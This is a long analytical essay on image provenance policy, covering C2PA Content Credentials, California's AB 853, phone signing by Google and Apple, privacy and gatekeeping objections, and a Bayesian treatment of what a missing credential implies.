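C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a photograph from which somebody has removed a tree using AI. The editing program's record links back to the original picture and marks the change with the IPTC category "Edited using Generative AI". It also gives the position of the altered area, a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, so that software can draw a box around it. In a 12-megapixel photograph, the rectangle would cover about 1.3 percent of the picture.

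Under the rules above, the photograph belongs in the AI-generated class, even though a camera recorded almost all of it. A name like "AI-made or AI-altered" would be more accurate. Young and colleagues treat mixed media as a separate category from authentic and fully synthetic media, and they expect most media to be mixed eventually. If they are right, California's two labels will fit fewer pictures over time.

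The size of the altered area is a poor guide to whether an edit matters. In January 2026, the White House shared a digitally altered photograph of a protester arrested in Minneapolis. The alterations added tears and darkened her skin, Rose reports. These edits changed the impression the picture gave but left most of the scene alone.

AB 853 is vague about how much AI editing counts. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* refers to content that an AI system "generated or substantially altered", but the committee's April 2026 summary of the Act's definitions has none for "substantially altered". The Act's exemption for minor changes does not clearly cover removing a tree from a picture. A platform could take "substantially" to mean the size of the change or its effect on the picture's meaning. Software can measure the size but would struggle to judge the effect on meaning.

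C2PA's categories avoid this problem because they cover any correction made with generative AI, however small, but they also put trivial edits in the same category as serious ones. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where the edits are and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer could then see that only the tree is missing, which seems better than asking a platform to decide whether the tree was important.

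Software also has to read the whole record. In another of C2PA's examples, an AI tool enhances an existing picture, and the record marks that step with the value normally used for pictures made entirely by AI. The record is still correct, because an earlier entry states that the tool opened an existing file. But a platform that searched only for that value would tell users that the whole photograph was AI-generated. The opposite error is possible when a person retouches an AI-generated picture by hand, because the latest entry describes human edits and the picture's origin is recorded further back.

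The second hard case is much more common. Phones often take several exposures in quick succession and merge them so that both a bright sky and a dark street are visible. The result is not a record of a single instant, and the merging software may use AI. In 2024, IPTC added a category for frames that a device merges automatically using signal processing or non-generative AI. The picture is therefore authentic. California law leads to the same result because it defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content resembling its training data, and simply merging frames does not do that.

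But a picture belongs with the AI-altered ones if the camera software uses a generative model to fill in details that the sensor did not record, such as the lettering on a distant sign, even if the photographer only pressed the shutter button. Viewers may not be able to rely on the added details. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah, a sheriff's office promoted a "much clearer image" of the suspect, made from real footage, then acknowledged that AI seemed to have altered it and might have distorted his glasses and the design on his shirt.

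Viewers depend on the phone maker to describe this processing honestly, because it happens before the phone signs the file. A record with only the information that AB 853 lists would not show whether the phone generated part of the picture, since the maker's name, the device and the time would be the same either way.

The third case is a genuine photograph that gains an AI label. The Assembly privacy committee describes people using an AI system "like a copy machine" by feeding in a real picture and getting back the same picture with a watermark. Young and colleagues call this kind of trick a reversal attack because it makes authentic content look synthetic. The copy goes into the AI-generated class because it has a readable AI label, even though nothing visible has changed.

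California's wording does not clearly resolve this either. An AI system that returns a picture essentially unchanged has not "substantially altered" it, but a platform that sees only the label cannot easily tell. C2PA recommends that when an AI tool uses a picture as a reference, its record list the picture as an input and carry over any credential the picture has. A checker could then trace the copy back to a signed camera original. But an attacker can avoid this by taking a screenshot first, which leaves the tool with no credential to carry over.

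The trick could increase the liar's dividend. An official who wants to discredit a genuine picture of the flooded street could run it through an AI tool, post the labeled copy, and present the label as proof that the flood was fake. A photographer who had kept the signed original could publish it, and its timestamp would normally be earlier than the copy's. Answering the official would be much harder if the photographer's phone did not sign pictures.

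## The case for showing proof where it exists and inferring nothing where it does not

Adam Rose expects that once signing is common, a missing credential will make people skeptical. Some supporters of signed cameras want platforms to display valid credentials but don't want a missing one to count against a picture. Viewers would judge an unsigned picture by other means, such as who posted it and what other sources report about the event. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent."

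### Google's two groups

Google has built a version of this idea into its Pixel 10 phones. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, criticize the usual approach of sorting pictures into "AI" and "not AI". They argue that if only AI pictures have labels, people wrongly conclude that unlabeled pictures are not AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google instead wants to separate media that comes with "verifiable proof of how it was made" from media that doesn't.

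These groups do not correspond to California's three classes. A signed photograph and a signed AI image both belong in the group with proof, and a viewer has to read the record to tell them apart. Google Cloud notes that under the C2PA standard an AI-generated image counts as "authentic" if valid credentials describe how it was made. The group without proof contains everything else, including the resident's flood picture if the phone was too old to sign it, a scanned family photograph, and an unlabeled AI-generated image of a flood.

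Google's products mostly present credential information modestly. Google Photos labels a normal Pixel 10 picture "Media captured with a camera", but only in the picture's "About" panel. Google also tells users that credentials do not show whether a photo is real or fake. *Determining trustworthiness through provenance and context*, by Google's policy staff, argues that whether a picture is AI-generated is a different question from whether it is trustworthy.

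A picture with proof is not necessarily more faithful to the scene than one without. Suppose the resident opens the unsigned flood picture in Google Photos. Google Photos adds no credential if the resident only crops the picture, but it signs the result if the resident uses AI to erase a lamppost. The altered copy then has proof of how it was made, at least for its last step, while the untouched original has none. This is consistent, because Google can vouch for an edit its own software made but not for a picture another phone took. But a viewer who assumed that pictures with proof were better would wrongly favor the altered copy over the original.

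Google sometimes draws conclusions from missing marks. According to its help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, if the Gemini app finds no SynthID watermark in a picture, Google's AI did not make it, though another company's might have. But the same page says the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, so it would be safer to conclude only that Gemini found no sign of Google's AI.

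### Whom the position protects

The human rights group WITNESS argued in March 2025 that a significant share of online content will always lack traceable provenance. People can use open-source AI tools that add no records, and an enormous amount of media is older than the technology. Some people also have good reasons not to sign, including the risk of surveillance. WITNESS concludes that content without verifiable provenance "should not be automatically discredited or undermined." It treats provenance as one marker of authenticity, alongside fact-checking, forensic analysis and personal or professional experience.

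WITNESS is particularly worried that people might trust one journalist's picture and doubt another's only because the second journalist had no access to a signing device, and that courts might dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it has no cryptographic metadata. C2PA similarly wrote, in an older document on the potential harms of its standard, that some creators will have legitimate reasons not to use its tools and that nobody should dismiss their content for that, especially if the standard becomes widespread.

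Because of the word "automatically", WITNESS's argument still allows an editor to weigh a missing credential against what is known about a particular source. If a news agency signed every picture it published, an editor who received an unsigned picture bearing the agency's name would have good reason to call the agency.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that the response to a doubtful picture should fit both the strength of the evidence and the consequences of being wrong. Their example is a score from an AI detector, which might justify a closer look at a picture but be far too weak for a public accusation. The same reasoning applies to a missing credential. An editor who checks an unsigned picture that turns out to be genuine loses a few minutes, whereas a platform that put a warning on every unsigned picture would cast doubt on everyone with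 an older phone.

### How Microsoft's study reached its advice

Young and colleagues at Microsoft arrived at similar advice by working through what a checker could find. They assumed that a secure cloud service had created a media file, signed it, and given it a watermark and a fingerprint, both linked to a stored copy of the manifest. They then considered how ordinary handling, errors or attacks might affect the file.

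The attached manifest could match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each had five possible results, such as a match, a mismatch or a checker error. Of the 75 combinations, the researchers listed the 60 they considered possible and sorted them into five outcomes.

| Outcome | Combinations | What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | 16 | The attached manifest matches the file | High |
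| Match | 4 | The attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file | High |
| Possible match | 8 | Only the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest that matches | Low or lowest |
| Media modified | 10 | The watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored manifest, but it doesn't match the file | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | 22 | Too little to determine where the file came from | Low, lowest or none |

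Only 20 of the 60 combinations support high confidence, and all of them depend on a manifest that matches the file exactly. In 16 of those 20, the watermark and fingerprint make no difference to the outcome. The researchers listed possible combinations and did not measure how often each one occurs, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. They expect most files to return no result until more people use C2PA.

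Requiring an exact match excludes many ordinary pictures. If a social network dropped the flood picture's manifest and shrank the picture, a surviving watermark might still lead to the stored manifest, but the result would only be "media modified" with low confidence. Young and colleagues require an exact match because a small edit can change what a picture means and still leave its fingerprint intact. They suggest that platforms explore adding their own manifests when they transform pictures.

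The researchers recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that any tool showing weaker results clearly distinguish them. Forensic investigators, journalists and civil society groups could still have access to the weaker signals, which they would weigh against other evidence. The researchers present this as a trade-off between showing "less content that's highly reliable or more content that's less reliable."

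A platform that shows only verified records also avoids endorsing forgers' claims, such as a false date in unsigned metadata.

The study also shows how much the meaning of an empty result depends on the starting assumptions. When a checker finds no manifest, no readable watermark and no matching fingerprint, the researchers comment "probable watermark removal". That is reasonable in their exercise, where every file started with a watermark, but it would be badly wrong for a picture from an ordinary phone, which never had one. Their exercise also assumed a secure cloud service, and they consider signing on an offline device less secure, so a valid camera credential may deserve less confidence than the table suggests.

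### What the position gives up

The main drawback is that an unsigned fake gets no warning. If someone made a picture of the flooded street with an open-source generator that adds no label, a checker that follows Microsoft's advice would display nothing, just as it would for a genuine picture from an old phone. Rose's approach would at least make some viewers hesitate. The gap is serious because deliberate deception is the reason many people want provenance rules.

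Supporters of the middle position can point to other tools, but these are weakest against a determined forger. Young and colleagues see AI detectors as the main defense when an attacker uses an open-source or custom-built model. They speculate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95 percent accurate on known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. But they cite research in which some detectors, when attacked, caught fewer than 30 percent of deepfakes. They add that the better a detector gets, the more people will trust it when it misses a fake.

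The position also puts less pressure on people to adopt signing. If a missing credential counted against a picture, photographers would want signing cameras to avoid suspicion. Under the middle position, their only reason to want one would be to have proof.

That benefit remains, however. Young and colleagues write that a digital signature on the original file is the only protection they would trust against a false claim that a real picture is fake. A resident whose phone did not sign the flood picture would have no such proof, but an official who dismissed the picture could not cite the missing credential as evidence that it was fake.

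### Whether a badge changes the pictures without one

Critics can object that putting a badge on some pictures changes how people see the rest. Google's own reasoning supports this objection. Lynch and Hanna worry that labels on AI pictures lead people to believe that unlabeled pictures are real. By the same logic, labels on camera pictures could lead people to believe that unlabeled pictures are fake. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, also argues that the absence of C2PA metadata can work against content.

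Viewers may soon see such badges regularly. In 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announced credential checks in the Gemini app, with Search and Chrome to follow. It also announced that Meta would start labeling media captured with a camera on Instagram. Google wrote that Instagram would recognize "authentic photos and videos" from Pixel phones. If two neighbors post pictures of the same flood and only one has a Pixel, the label may make the other's picture look doubtful, although Google makes no claim about that picture. Google sells the phones that earn the label, so it benefits if people come to value the label.

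Newsrooms face the same difficulty inside a single publication. In *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report that draws on a workshop with journalists and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note that many news organizations depend on freelancers and social media sources whose devices may not sign their pictures. Some organizations send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't sign, because they fear surveillance. Those pictures, the ones readers most need reassurance about, would then appear unverified beside signed ones from safer assignments.

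C2PA has not followed the principle of inferring nothing from a missing credential. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) advises organizations to "treat content with missing or invalid Content Credentials cautiously." Caution is milder than dismissal, and it makes sense when an agency checks files that its own staff should have signed. But the guidance makes no exception for files from outside the organization, and it treats a missing credential like an invalid one, even though an invalid one at least shows that something went wrong.

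Supporters can reply that their advice concerns what platforms display and how institutions behave, which they can influence, rather than what each viewer privately thinks. A platform that displays nothing on unsigned pictures at least avoids endorsing suspicion of them, and a court can adopt a rule against dismissing unsigned evidence. I think this is a fair defense, but supporters who make it concede that some viewers will distrust unsigned pictures anyway.

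Platforms could soften the effect by showing credentials only when someone asks, as Google Photos and Gemini do. Few viewers would then notice that one neighbor's picture had a credential and the other's did not. But few would see the proof either, including people who had just heard an official call a genuine picture fake.

Young and colleagues accept that showing nothing when provenance is missing may not always work. As provenance spreads, they write, people "may grow increasingly skeptical of the authenticity of content lacking provenance". If so, they think the makers of checking tools may want to start showing results where provenance "cannot be asserted". People would then need contextual or forensic evidence to judge the content. The researchers give the example of citizens who record human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. They also recommend that checking sites explain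 the situations in which they cannot reach a conclusion.

An explicit message, such as one telling viewers that most genuine pictures have no credential, could correct a false impression, but it could also make things worse by drawing attention to the missing credential. In an experiment summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people generally trusted media less when the interface marked its provenance as incomplete. The wording would matter a great deal, and Young and colleagues do not propose any.

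California may force platforms to decide how to treat pictures without provenance data before anyone has settled the question, because from January 2027 they must show users whether a picture has such data. A platform could argue that the lack of a badge is enough, or it could put a notice on every picture without the data. If platforms choose the notice, it will appear on most genuine photographs, because the law's requirements for camera makers do not begin until a year later.

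## The case against a requirement

Groups with little else in common oppose camera mandates. Technology trade associations object to the cost. Civil liberties advocates fear that a few companies would control whose pictures count as genuine, and human rights workers worry about what a picture's record could reveal about the photographer. Some of these critics want cameras to be able to sign pictures and object only to how a law might require it, so it matters whether each complaint applies to any mandate or only to a badly drafted one.

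### Cost and timing

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, led the industry opposition in California. In August 2024, TechNet (2024) and three other business groups opposed AB 3211, the forerunner of AB 853, arguing in part that the bill's rules for new recording devices were "technically infeasible and commercially impracticable." They wrote that only a handful of devices could record provenance and that it was unclear whether any video camera could.

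By September 2025 the legislature had postponed AB 853's camera rules to 2028, and the coalition's argument had changed somewhat. In TechNet's *Floor Alert*, the coalition welcomed the delay but warned against locking in rigid rules while C2PA and similar groups were still developing standards, and before SB 942 had taken effect. It called the device rules "commercially impractical", especially for equipment sold to businesses, whose needs differ from those of consumers, and predicted higher costs "with little demonstrated benefit."

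The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told senators that, according to its members, complying with the draft would range from "extremely costly to technologically infeasible." It expected startups and smaller firms to suffer most, because they lack the lawyers and engineers of large companies. In August 2025 the association asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill.

Neither group gave a dollar figure. The association's estimate also covered platforms and hosting services, so it doesn't show how much of the expected cost came from cameras. Individual camera makers stayed out of the public debate. The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis lists four organizations opposed to AB 853, three of them trade associations, and no camera or phone company on either side. Manufacturers may have found the duty bearable or preferred to let their associations speak for them.

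The claim that the technology is not ready has weakened, at least for expensive phones. Google's Pixel 10, announced in August 2025, attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph taken with its own camera app. In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in which the camera sensor itself signs the picture data. But both companies relied on custom hardware that a maker of cheap phones or doorbell cameras may not have, and Apple's mode works only with the main camera sensor. AB 853 also covers voice recorders and video cameras, and progress on phone photographs is little evidence that those devices are ready.

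The cost depends heavily on what AB 853 requires. If ordinary EXIF metadata is enough, compliance should cost most manufacturers very little, but viewers would also gain very little. If the law requires signatures, viewers would gain more, but manufacturers would have to pay for secure key storage, certificates and a security evaluation. A fair argument for or against the law has to use the same reading of it to estimate both the cost and the benefit.

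As an alternative, TechNet proposed in 2024 requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one product that can record provenance. Customers who wanted the feature would pay for it, and lawmakers could phase in wider requirements later. This would make signing cameras available to people who already know they need proof. It would do much less for bystanders who unexpectedly film a shooting, and they are one of the main reasons for a mandate.

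Lawmakers could meet most of the cost objection without abandoning the policy. They could start with expensive phones, give small manufacturers more time, or excuse a company when the cost would be unreasonable. The May 2025 draft came close to the last option. It required the listed information only to the extent "technically feasible and reasonable", according to the July analysis, but the enacted text has no reasonableness test. An exemption for business equipment would be harder to write well, because companies also buy ordinary phones and a court may need to verify footage from a shop's security camera.

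The complaint about "little demonstrated benefit" is different because better drafting cannot resolve it. If signed pictures do not help viewers, even a cheap mandate wastes money.

### Who decides which signatures count

In December 2024, Gillmor and Stanley, a technologist and a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), warned that content authentication could become "a technically-enforced oligopoly on journalistic media." They imagine a future in which credentials are standard and people distrust anything without one. A newspaper editor receives a video last signed by an editing program that "a creative kid wrote at home." The editor can't tell whether the kid signs only honest edits or keeps the private key safe. The sensible choice is to accept only signatures from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple, so a journalist who wants the newspaper to trust a video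 has to use those companies' software.

The same logic applies to people who modify their own devices. Low Entropy's *C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM*, an anonymous 2023 post, points out that a camera's signature means something only if the owner cannot change how the camera works, because otherwise the owner could make it sign anything. The author thinks few people would mind losing the ability to sign pictures on a modified camera and is more concerned about editing software. A program that signs its output has to hide the private key from the person who owns the computer, which the author compares with digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films or music they have bought.

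C2PA rejects the comparison to DRM in its *FAQs*, explaining that DRM restricts how people use content, while Content Credentials only record its history. This is true of the pictures, but the anonymous author is complaining about control over the device and the software, which C2PA's answer does not address.

C2PA has a better reply to the charge of oligopoly. Anyone can read and implement the standard without paying a license fee or joining the coalition, so the kid can build an editor that writes correctly formatted records. But a checker will call those records "Trusted" only if the program has a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list, and getting one takes several steps:

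- The developer signs a legal agreement with the conformance program.
- The developer shows that the product follows the technical specification.
- The developer submits a security document that, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, typically explains how the product generates and stores its keys and prevents unauthorized signing.
- Once C2PA has approved the product, the developer obtains a certificate from a listed authority, which sets its own fee.

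DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, describes conformance as "closer to product certification than open-source participation." Developers had an easier route through the end of 2025. They could buy a certificate from any authority and ask C2PA to add it to an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. C2PA now lets checkers ignore that list.

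The fees may not be the main obstacle. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove announced that his company, SSL.com, would give approved products a free Level 1 certificate for one year, with up to 10,000 timestamps. He argued that expensive certificates would produce a standard that "only enterprises can fully participate in." SSL.com sells a premium tier, so the offer is also marketing. It would help a small developer get started, but a thousand users taking ten pictures each would use up the timestamps. The developer would also still need a legal agreement, a security document and an approved product, which are hard for a volunteer project with no company behind it to obtain.

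Open-source software has a further problem because its users are free to change it, while C2PA approves a particular product with particular protections. A volunteer group could run an approved signing service on its own server, but it could not let every user change the program and still sign in the group's name.

Large companies also hold several positions in the system. C2PA's steering committee governs the program, according to Trust Over IP, a project that develops rules for digital trust systems. Google sits on that committee, issues C2PA certificates and makes a phone whose camera app needs them. Lynch and Hanna, writing for Google in 2025, stated that Android apps were the only mobile apps that could then reach Level 2. Google's certificate service also checks that a phone has started up with a Google-certified version of Android. A phone whose owner had replaced the operating system,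 perhaps for privacy, would presumably fail this check. None of this shows that Google has treated a competitor unfairly, but a competitor would have reason to want an independent body in charge.

Some gatekeeping would remain no matter how fairly C2PA ran its program. A signature is useful only if the viewer knows whose keys to accept, and few viewers can investigate thousands of signers. Certificates solved a similar problem for websites and are now free and automatic, but a basic one confirms only that the applicant controls the web address. A C2PA certificate also covers how securely a product handles its keys, which is harder to check automatically. A mandate for signatures that viewers can rely on would therefore give somebody the power to exclude signers, even if the law required fair fees, published reasons and an appeal.

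AB 853 mostly avoids the problem because it does not require a signature or name C2PA. It also does not tell platforms to treat unsigned pictures as untrustworthy, the condition that makes Gillmor and Stanley's example worrying. But lawmakers may expect platforms to do something close to that. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a framework for sorting content "as either authentic or artificial", which has no category for a genuine picture from an unapproved device.

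The anonymous author argues more broadly that while most pictures have no record, a liar can leave the record out and nobody will notice. To make a missing record noticeable, companies would have to bring nearly all cameras and editing software under tighter control. The author concludes that the system either fails or becomes oppressive. This argument succeeds against anyone who wants viewers to distrust unsigned pictures, but it is much weaker against a policy that uses credentials only as positive evidence. The author also concedes that provenance might help when people dispute whether a picture is authentic.

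### What a record could reveal about the photographer

The most detailed privacy objection comes from WITNESS, a human rights organization that supports provenance technology. In July 2026 it published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which uses seven scenarios to explore how people could misuse the system. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose distribution partners require software that supports C2PA. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it, and by default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened.

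She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition. She sends the clip to a press freedom organization, intending to stay anonymous, but her name is attached to it.

The name in this story comes from an optional identity extension to the C2PA standard. C2PA states that its core specification does not support attributing content to individuals or organizations. AB 853 does not require a name either, so a manufacturer could comply without creating this danger. But the filmmaker's main problem is that she doesn't know what her software records, and AB 853 does little to prevent that because the legislature dropped the notice requirement.

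WITNESS also warns that someone could identify a photographer by combining details from many pictures, none of which is sensitive alone. A government could collect the places, times and device information in an activist's published photographs and map the activist's movements. It could also require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, and WITNESS notes that this would need no change to the C2PA specification. In another scenario, summarized by the law firm Marks & Clerk, a person loses the chance to work in content verification because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable.

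Masnick considers identity requirements close to inevitable once marking becomes mandatory. WITNESS's scenarios do not establish that, because they describe what could happen, not what governments have done. WITNESS still considers provenance worth having. In its *Trustworthy by Design*, staff member Jacobo Castellanos calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" that needs safeguards against surveillance.

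Even AB 853's short list of information (maker, model, version, date and time) could expose a source. Suppose the street flooded because the pumps at a nearby station were off. An employee photographs the idle pumps and sends the picture anonymously to a reporter, who posts it online. The station's manager knows that 60 people were on site that afternoon. If one person in 15 has that model of phone, four suspects remain, and the software version may reduce the number further. At a demonstration of 30,000 people, the same information would leave 2,000. The record is therefore most dangerous to insiders, who often have the most important pictures.

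Phones already put this information in EXIF metadata, so the employee faces some of this risk today. A mandate could increase it. Social networks often delete metadata from uploaded pictures, which accidentally protects careless sources, but from January 2027 California will forbid large platforms from knowingly deleting some of it. A signature would also make the record more damaging, because the employee could no longer argue that somebody had typed in a false phone model or time.

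California's main protection is its distinction between system and personal provenance data. Platforms must keep system data, such as the type of device, which by definition cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. They need not keep personal information or unique device information that can be linked to someone. This works well for names and serial numbers but badly for the pumping station, where the phone model narrows the possibilities to four people. A platform has no way to know that, because a phone model does not generally identify anyone.

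The definition of personal provenance data also has a gap. According to the July 2025 analysis, it excludes anything contained in a digital signature. The Act forbids platforms from knowingly removing signatures. If a future camera or editing program put the photographer's name in its signature, the law would appear to protect the name from deletion. The legislature could close this gap with one sentence.

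### Signatures that do not identify the camera

A signature can reveal who took a picture even when the written record does not name the photographer. Canon and Reuters gave each camera in their prototype its own permanent key, so anyone who collected pictures from one camera could see that the same key had signed them all. If the photographer had posted one of those pictures under their own name, the others would no longer be anonymous.

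Google addresses this on the Pixel 10 by using each key and certificate for only one picture, so two photographs from the same phone have no key in common. Google then has to issue many certificates without learning who is requesting them. The usual method, asking users to sign in, would create a record connecting each person to their certificates. Google instead has the phone's hardware prove that the request comes from a genuine device running the genuine app. It also promises not to log internet addresses that could link a certificate to a user. Outsiders can see that the keys are different, but users have to trust Google about the logs.

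Apple takes the opposite approach and signs every finished picture with the same key. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, describes the process in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Each sensor signs its raw data with its own key, and the phone keeps the result as a "digital negative." If the user wants a public version, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which check the sensor's signature, turn the data into a viewable image and sign it with Apple's key. The published image shows that it came from an iPhone but not which one. Gregory praises Apple for not tying trust in a picture to the photographer's identity.

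A photo's unprocessed original can reveal more than the finished picture. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate...* (August 2026) describes a warning in test software that some ways of sharing all of a photo's data could include unique hardware identifiers and uncropped footage. A source who had cropped out a colleague's face might accidentally send the uncropped version.

Apple's design also makes photographers depend on Apple's servers, a dependence that developers criticized online, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple says that it cannot see the image and that outside experts can examine the server software, as quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). But Apple can also revoke every picture from a particular sensor, so its system presumably keeps some way to connect pictures with sensors, even if outsiders cannot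 use it.

Apple criticizes systems based on C2PA for tying images to the public identity of a device or person. The standard doesn't require this, as Google's phones show, but some manufacturers choose to do it. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) describes other options, ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. Its example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that they work for a news agency without revealing their name. The agency itself doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, in case a government forces it to disclose what it knows.

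A mandate could do two things that AB 853 does not. It could require manufacturers to prevent strangers from linking pictures through their signatures, without specifying how. It could also let devices record the date without the exact time, though this would make it harder to prove that a picture showed a particular event.

### What better drafting cannot fix

Some of these repairs conflict. If California required signatures to make the records secure, it would raise manufacturers' costs and give the certificate authorities more power. If it also required a new key for each picture, a million phones that each took 2,000 pictures a year would need 2 billion certificates annually. Google can run a service that issues certificates on that scale for itself, but a small camera maker would probably have to buy the service, perhaps from a competitor.

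The default setting poses a similar problem. For more than a decade, Gregory has wanted every camera to have a mode for recording trustworthy evidence, and Apple's version is off unless the photographer chooses it. An optional mode protects the pumping station employee, who never turns it on, but it doesn't help a bystander who didn't expect to need proof. AB 853 requires a record by default, so Apple's mode alone would not satisfy it, although ordinary metadata might. A clear notice and an easy way to turn records off, as in the Illinois bill, would be a reasonable compromise, but some people would ignore the notice and some would regret their choice.

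Two objections apply to almost any signature mandate. First, somebody has to decide which signers to trust. Second, manufacturers sell the same phones in many countries, so the law would also spread signing technology to countries whose governments California cannot control. A government that wanted to require identity credentials would find much of the equipment already in place. A careful law can reduce both risks, and AB 853 largely avoids the first because it does not require signatures. However, a forger can write an unsigned record in seconds.

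## What a missing credential tells a viewer

Rose is skeptical of unsigned pictures, while WITNESS refuses to discredit them automatically. They could both be right, at different times or about different pictures. A missing credential is evidence that a picture is AI-generated only if AI-generated pictures lack credentials more often than genuine ones do.

### When a missing credential points to AI

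Three numbers determine the answer:

- Coverage, written c, is the share of genuine camera pictures that reach the viewer with a valid capture credential.
- AI-label reach, written a, is the share of AI-generated pictures that reach the viewer with a readable AI label.
- The false-credential rate, written f, is the share of AI-generated pictures that reach the viewer with a capture credential they should not have, perhaps because a forger pointed a signing camera at a screen.

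All three describe pictures as the viewer receives them. A phone that signs every picture does not raise c if social networks strip the credentials before anyone sees the pictures.

A share 1 − c of genuine pictures reaches the viewer with a missing credential. AI-generated pictures stay out of the unknown class if they have an AI label or a false capture credential, which leaves a share of 1 − a − f. (A picture with both counts toward a, because the AI label takes priority.) Dividing the second share by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a missing credential appears on AI-generated pictures than on genuine ones:

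likelihood ratio = (1 − a − f) / (1 − c)

If the ratio is 1, a missing credential is equally common in both groups and gives the viewer no evidence either way. A ratio above 1 points toward AI, and a ratio below 1 points toward a genuine picture. The ratio is above 1 when 1 − a − f is larger than 1 − c, that is, when c is larger than a + f.

Suppose capture credentials reach viewers on 30 percent of genuine pictures and AI labels reach them on 25 percent of AI-generated ones. If there are no false credentials, 75 percent of AI-generated pictures and 70 percent of genuine ones lack a credential. The ratio is 0.75 / 0.70, or about 1.07, so a missing credential is very slight evidence that a picture is AI-generated. If forgers also get false credentials onto another 10 percent of AI-generated pictures, the ratio falls to 0.65 / 0.70, or about 0.93, and a missing credential becomes slight evidence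 that a picture is genuine.

The formula leaves out genuine pictures that wrongly have an AI label, such as copies made by running a real photograph through an AI tool. Including them would raise the ratio a little, because it would take genuine pictures out of the unknown class. If 1 percent of genuine pictures had such a label and c were 0.5, the denominator would be 0.49 instead of 0.50. The formula also leaves out drawings and other pictures that come from neither a camera nor an AI system.

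A picture with no credential lacks both an AI label and a capture credential. The missing AI label is a reason to think the picture is genuine, because some AI-generated pictures have one. The missing capture credential is a reason to think the picture is AI-generated, because some genuine pictures have one. When f is zero, the missing label multiplies the odds that the picture is AI-generated by 1 − a, and the missing capture credential multiplies them by 1 / (1 − c).

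Under California's scheme, therefore, better labelling by AI companies makes an unmarked picture more likely to be genuine, while more signing by cameras makes it less likely. The duty on AI companies started first, so if their labels are still attached when pictures reach the viewer, the marked share of AI pictures (a) could stay above the marked share of genuine pictures (c) for some time. An unmarked picture would then be slightly more likely to be genuine than a picture chosen at random.

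### A thousand pictures

The likelihood ratio only measures how far a viewer should adjust an earlier estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the viewer multiplies the earlier odds that a picture is AI-generated by the ratio. If one picture in five is AI-generated, the odds are 1 to 4. A ratio of 2 changes them to 2 to 4, which is a one-in-three chance.

Counting pictures gives the same answer. Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 pictures, 200 AI-generated and 800 from cameras, and no AI-generated picture has a false credential.

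| Coverage (c) | AI-label reach (a) | Likelihood ratio | Genuine pictures without a credential | AI-generated pictures without a credential | AI share of the unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 760 | 200 | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 400 | 200 | 33.3% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 400 | 80 | 16.7% |

When 5 percent of genuine pictures are signed, a missing credential raises the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 20 percent to 20.8 percent, which is too small a change to act on. Even when half of genuine pictures are signed, two out of three unsigned pictures are genuine. A missing credential becomes strong evidence only when few genuine pictures are still unsigned. An AI-generated picture is twice as likely as a genuine one to lack a credential at 50 percent coverage, 20 times as likely at 95 percent, and 50 times as likely at 98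 percent.

A viewer who treated "unknown" as "fake" would wrongly reject all the genuine pictures in the fourth column, which is 760 of the 800 genuine pictures at 5 percent coverage, 400 at 50 percent and 40 at 95 percent. With c at 0.5 and a at 0.6, the viewer would still reject 400 genuine pictures but would avoid only 80 AI-generated ones.

The opposite policy, accepting every unmarked picture as genuine, would let through 200 AI-generated pictures when a is zero and 80 when a is 0.6. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting unmarked pictures is better only in the table's row for 95 percent coverage. The two policies make the same number of mistakes at 75 percent coverage when a is zero, since 200 genuine and 200 AI-generated pictures then have no credential, and at 90 percent coverage when a is 0.6.

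This is a much stricter test than requiring c to be larger than a + f. If a and f are zero and coverage is between 0 and 75 percent, a missing credential is some evidence of AI, but the picture is still probably genuine. People who argue about whether a missing credential "means anything" may be asking different questions, one whether it shifts the odds and the other whether it settles the matter.

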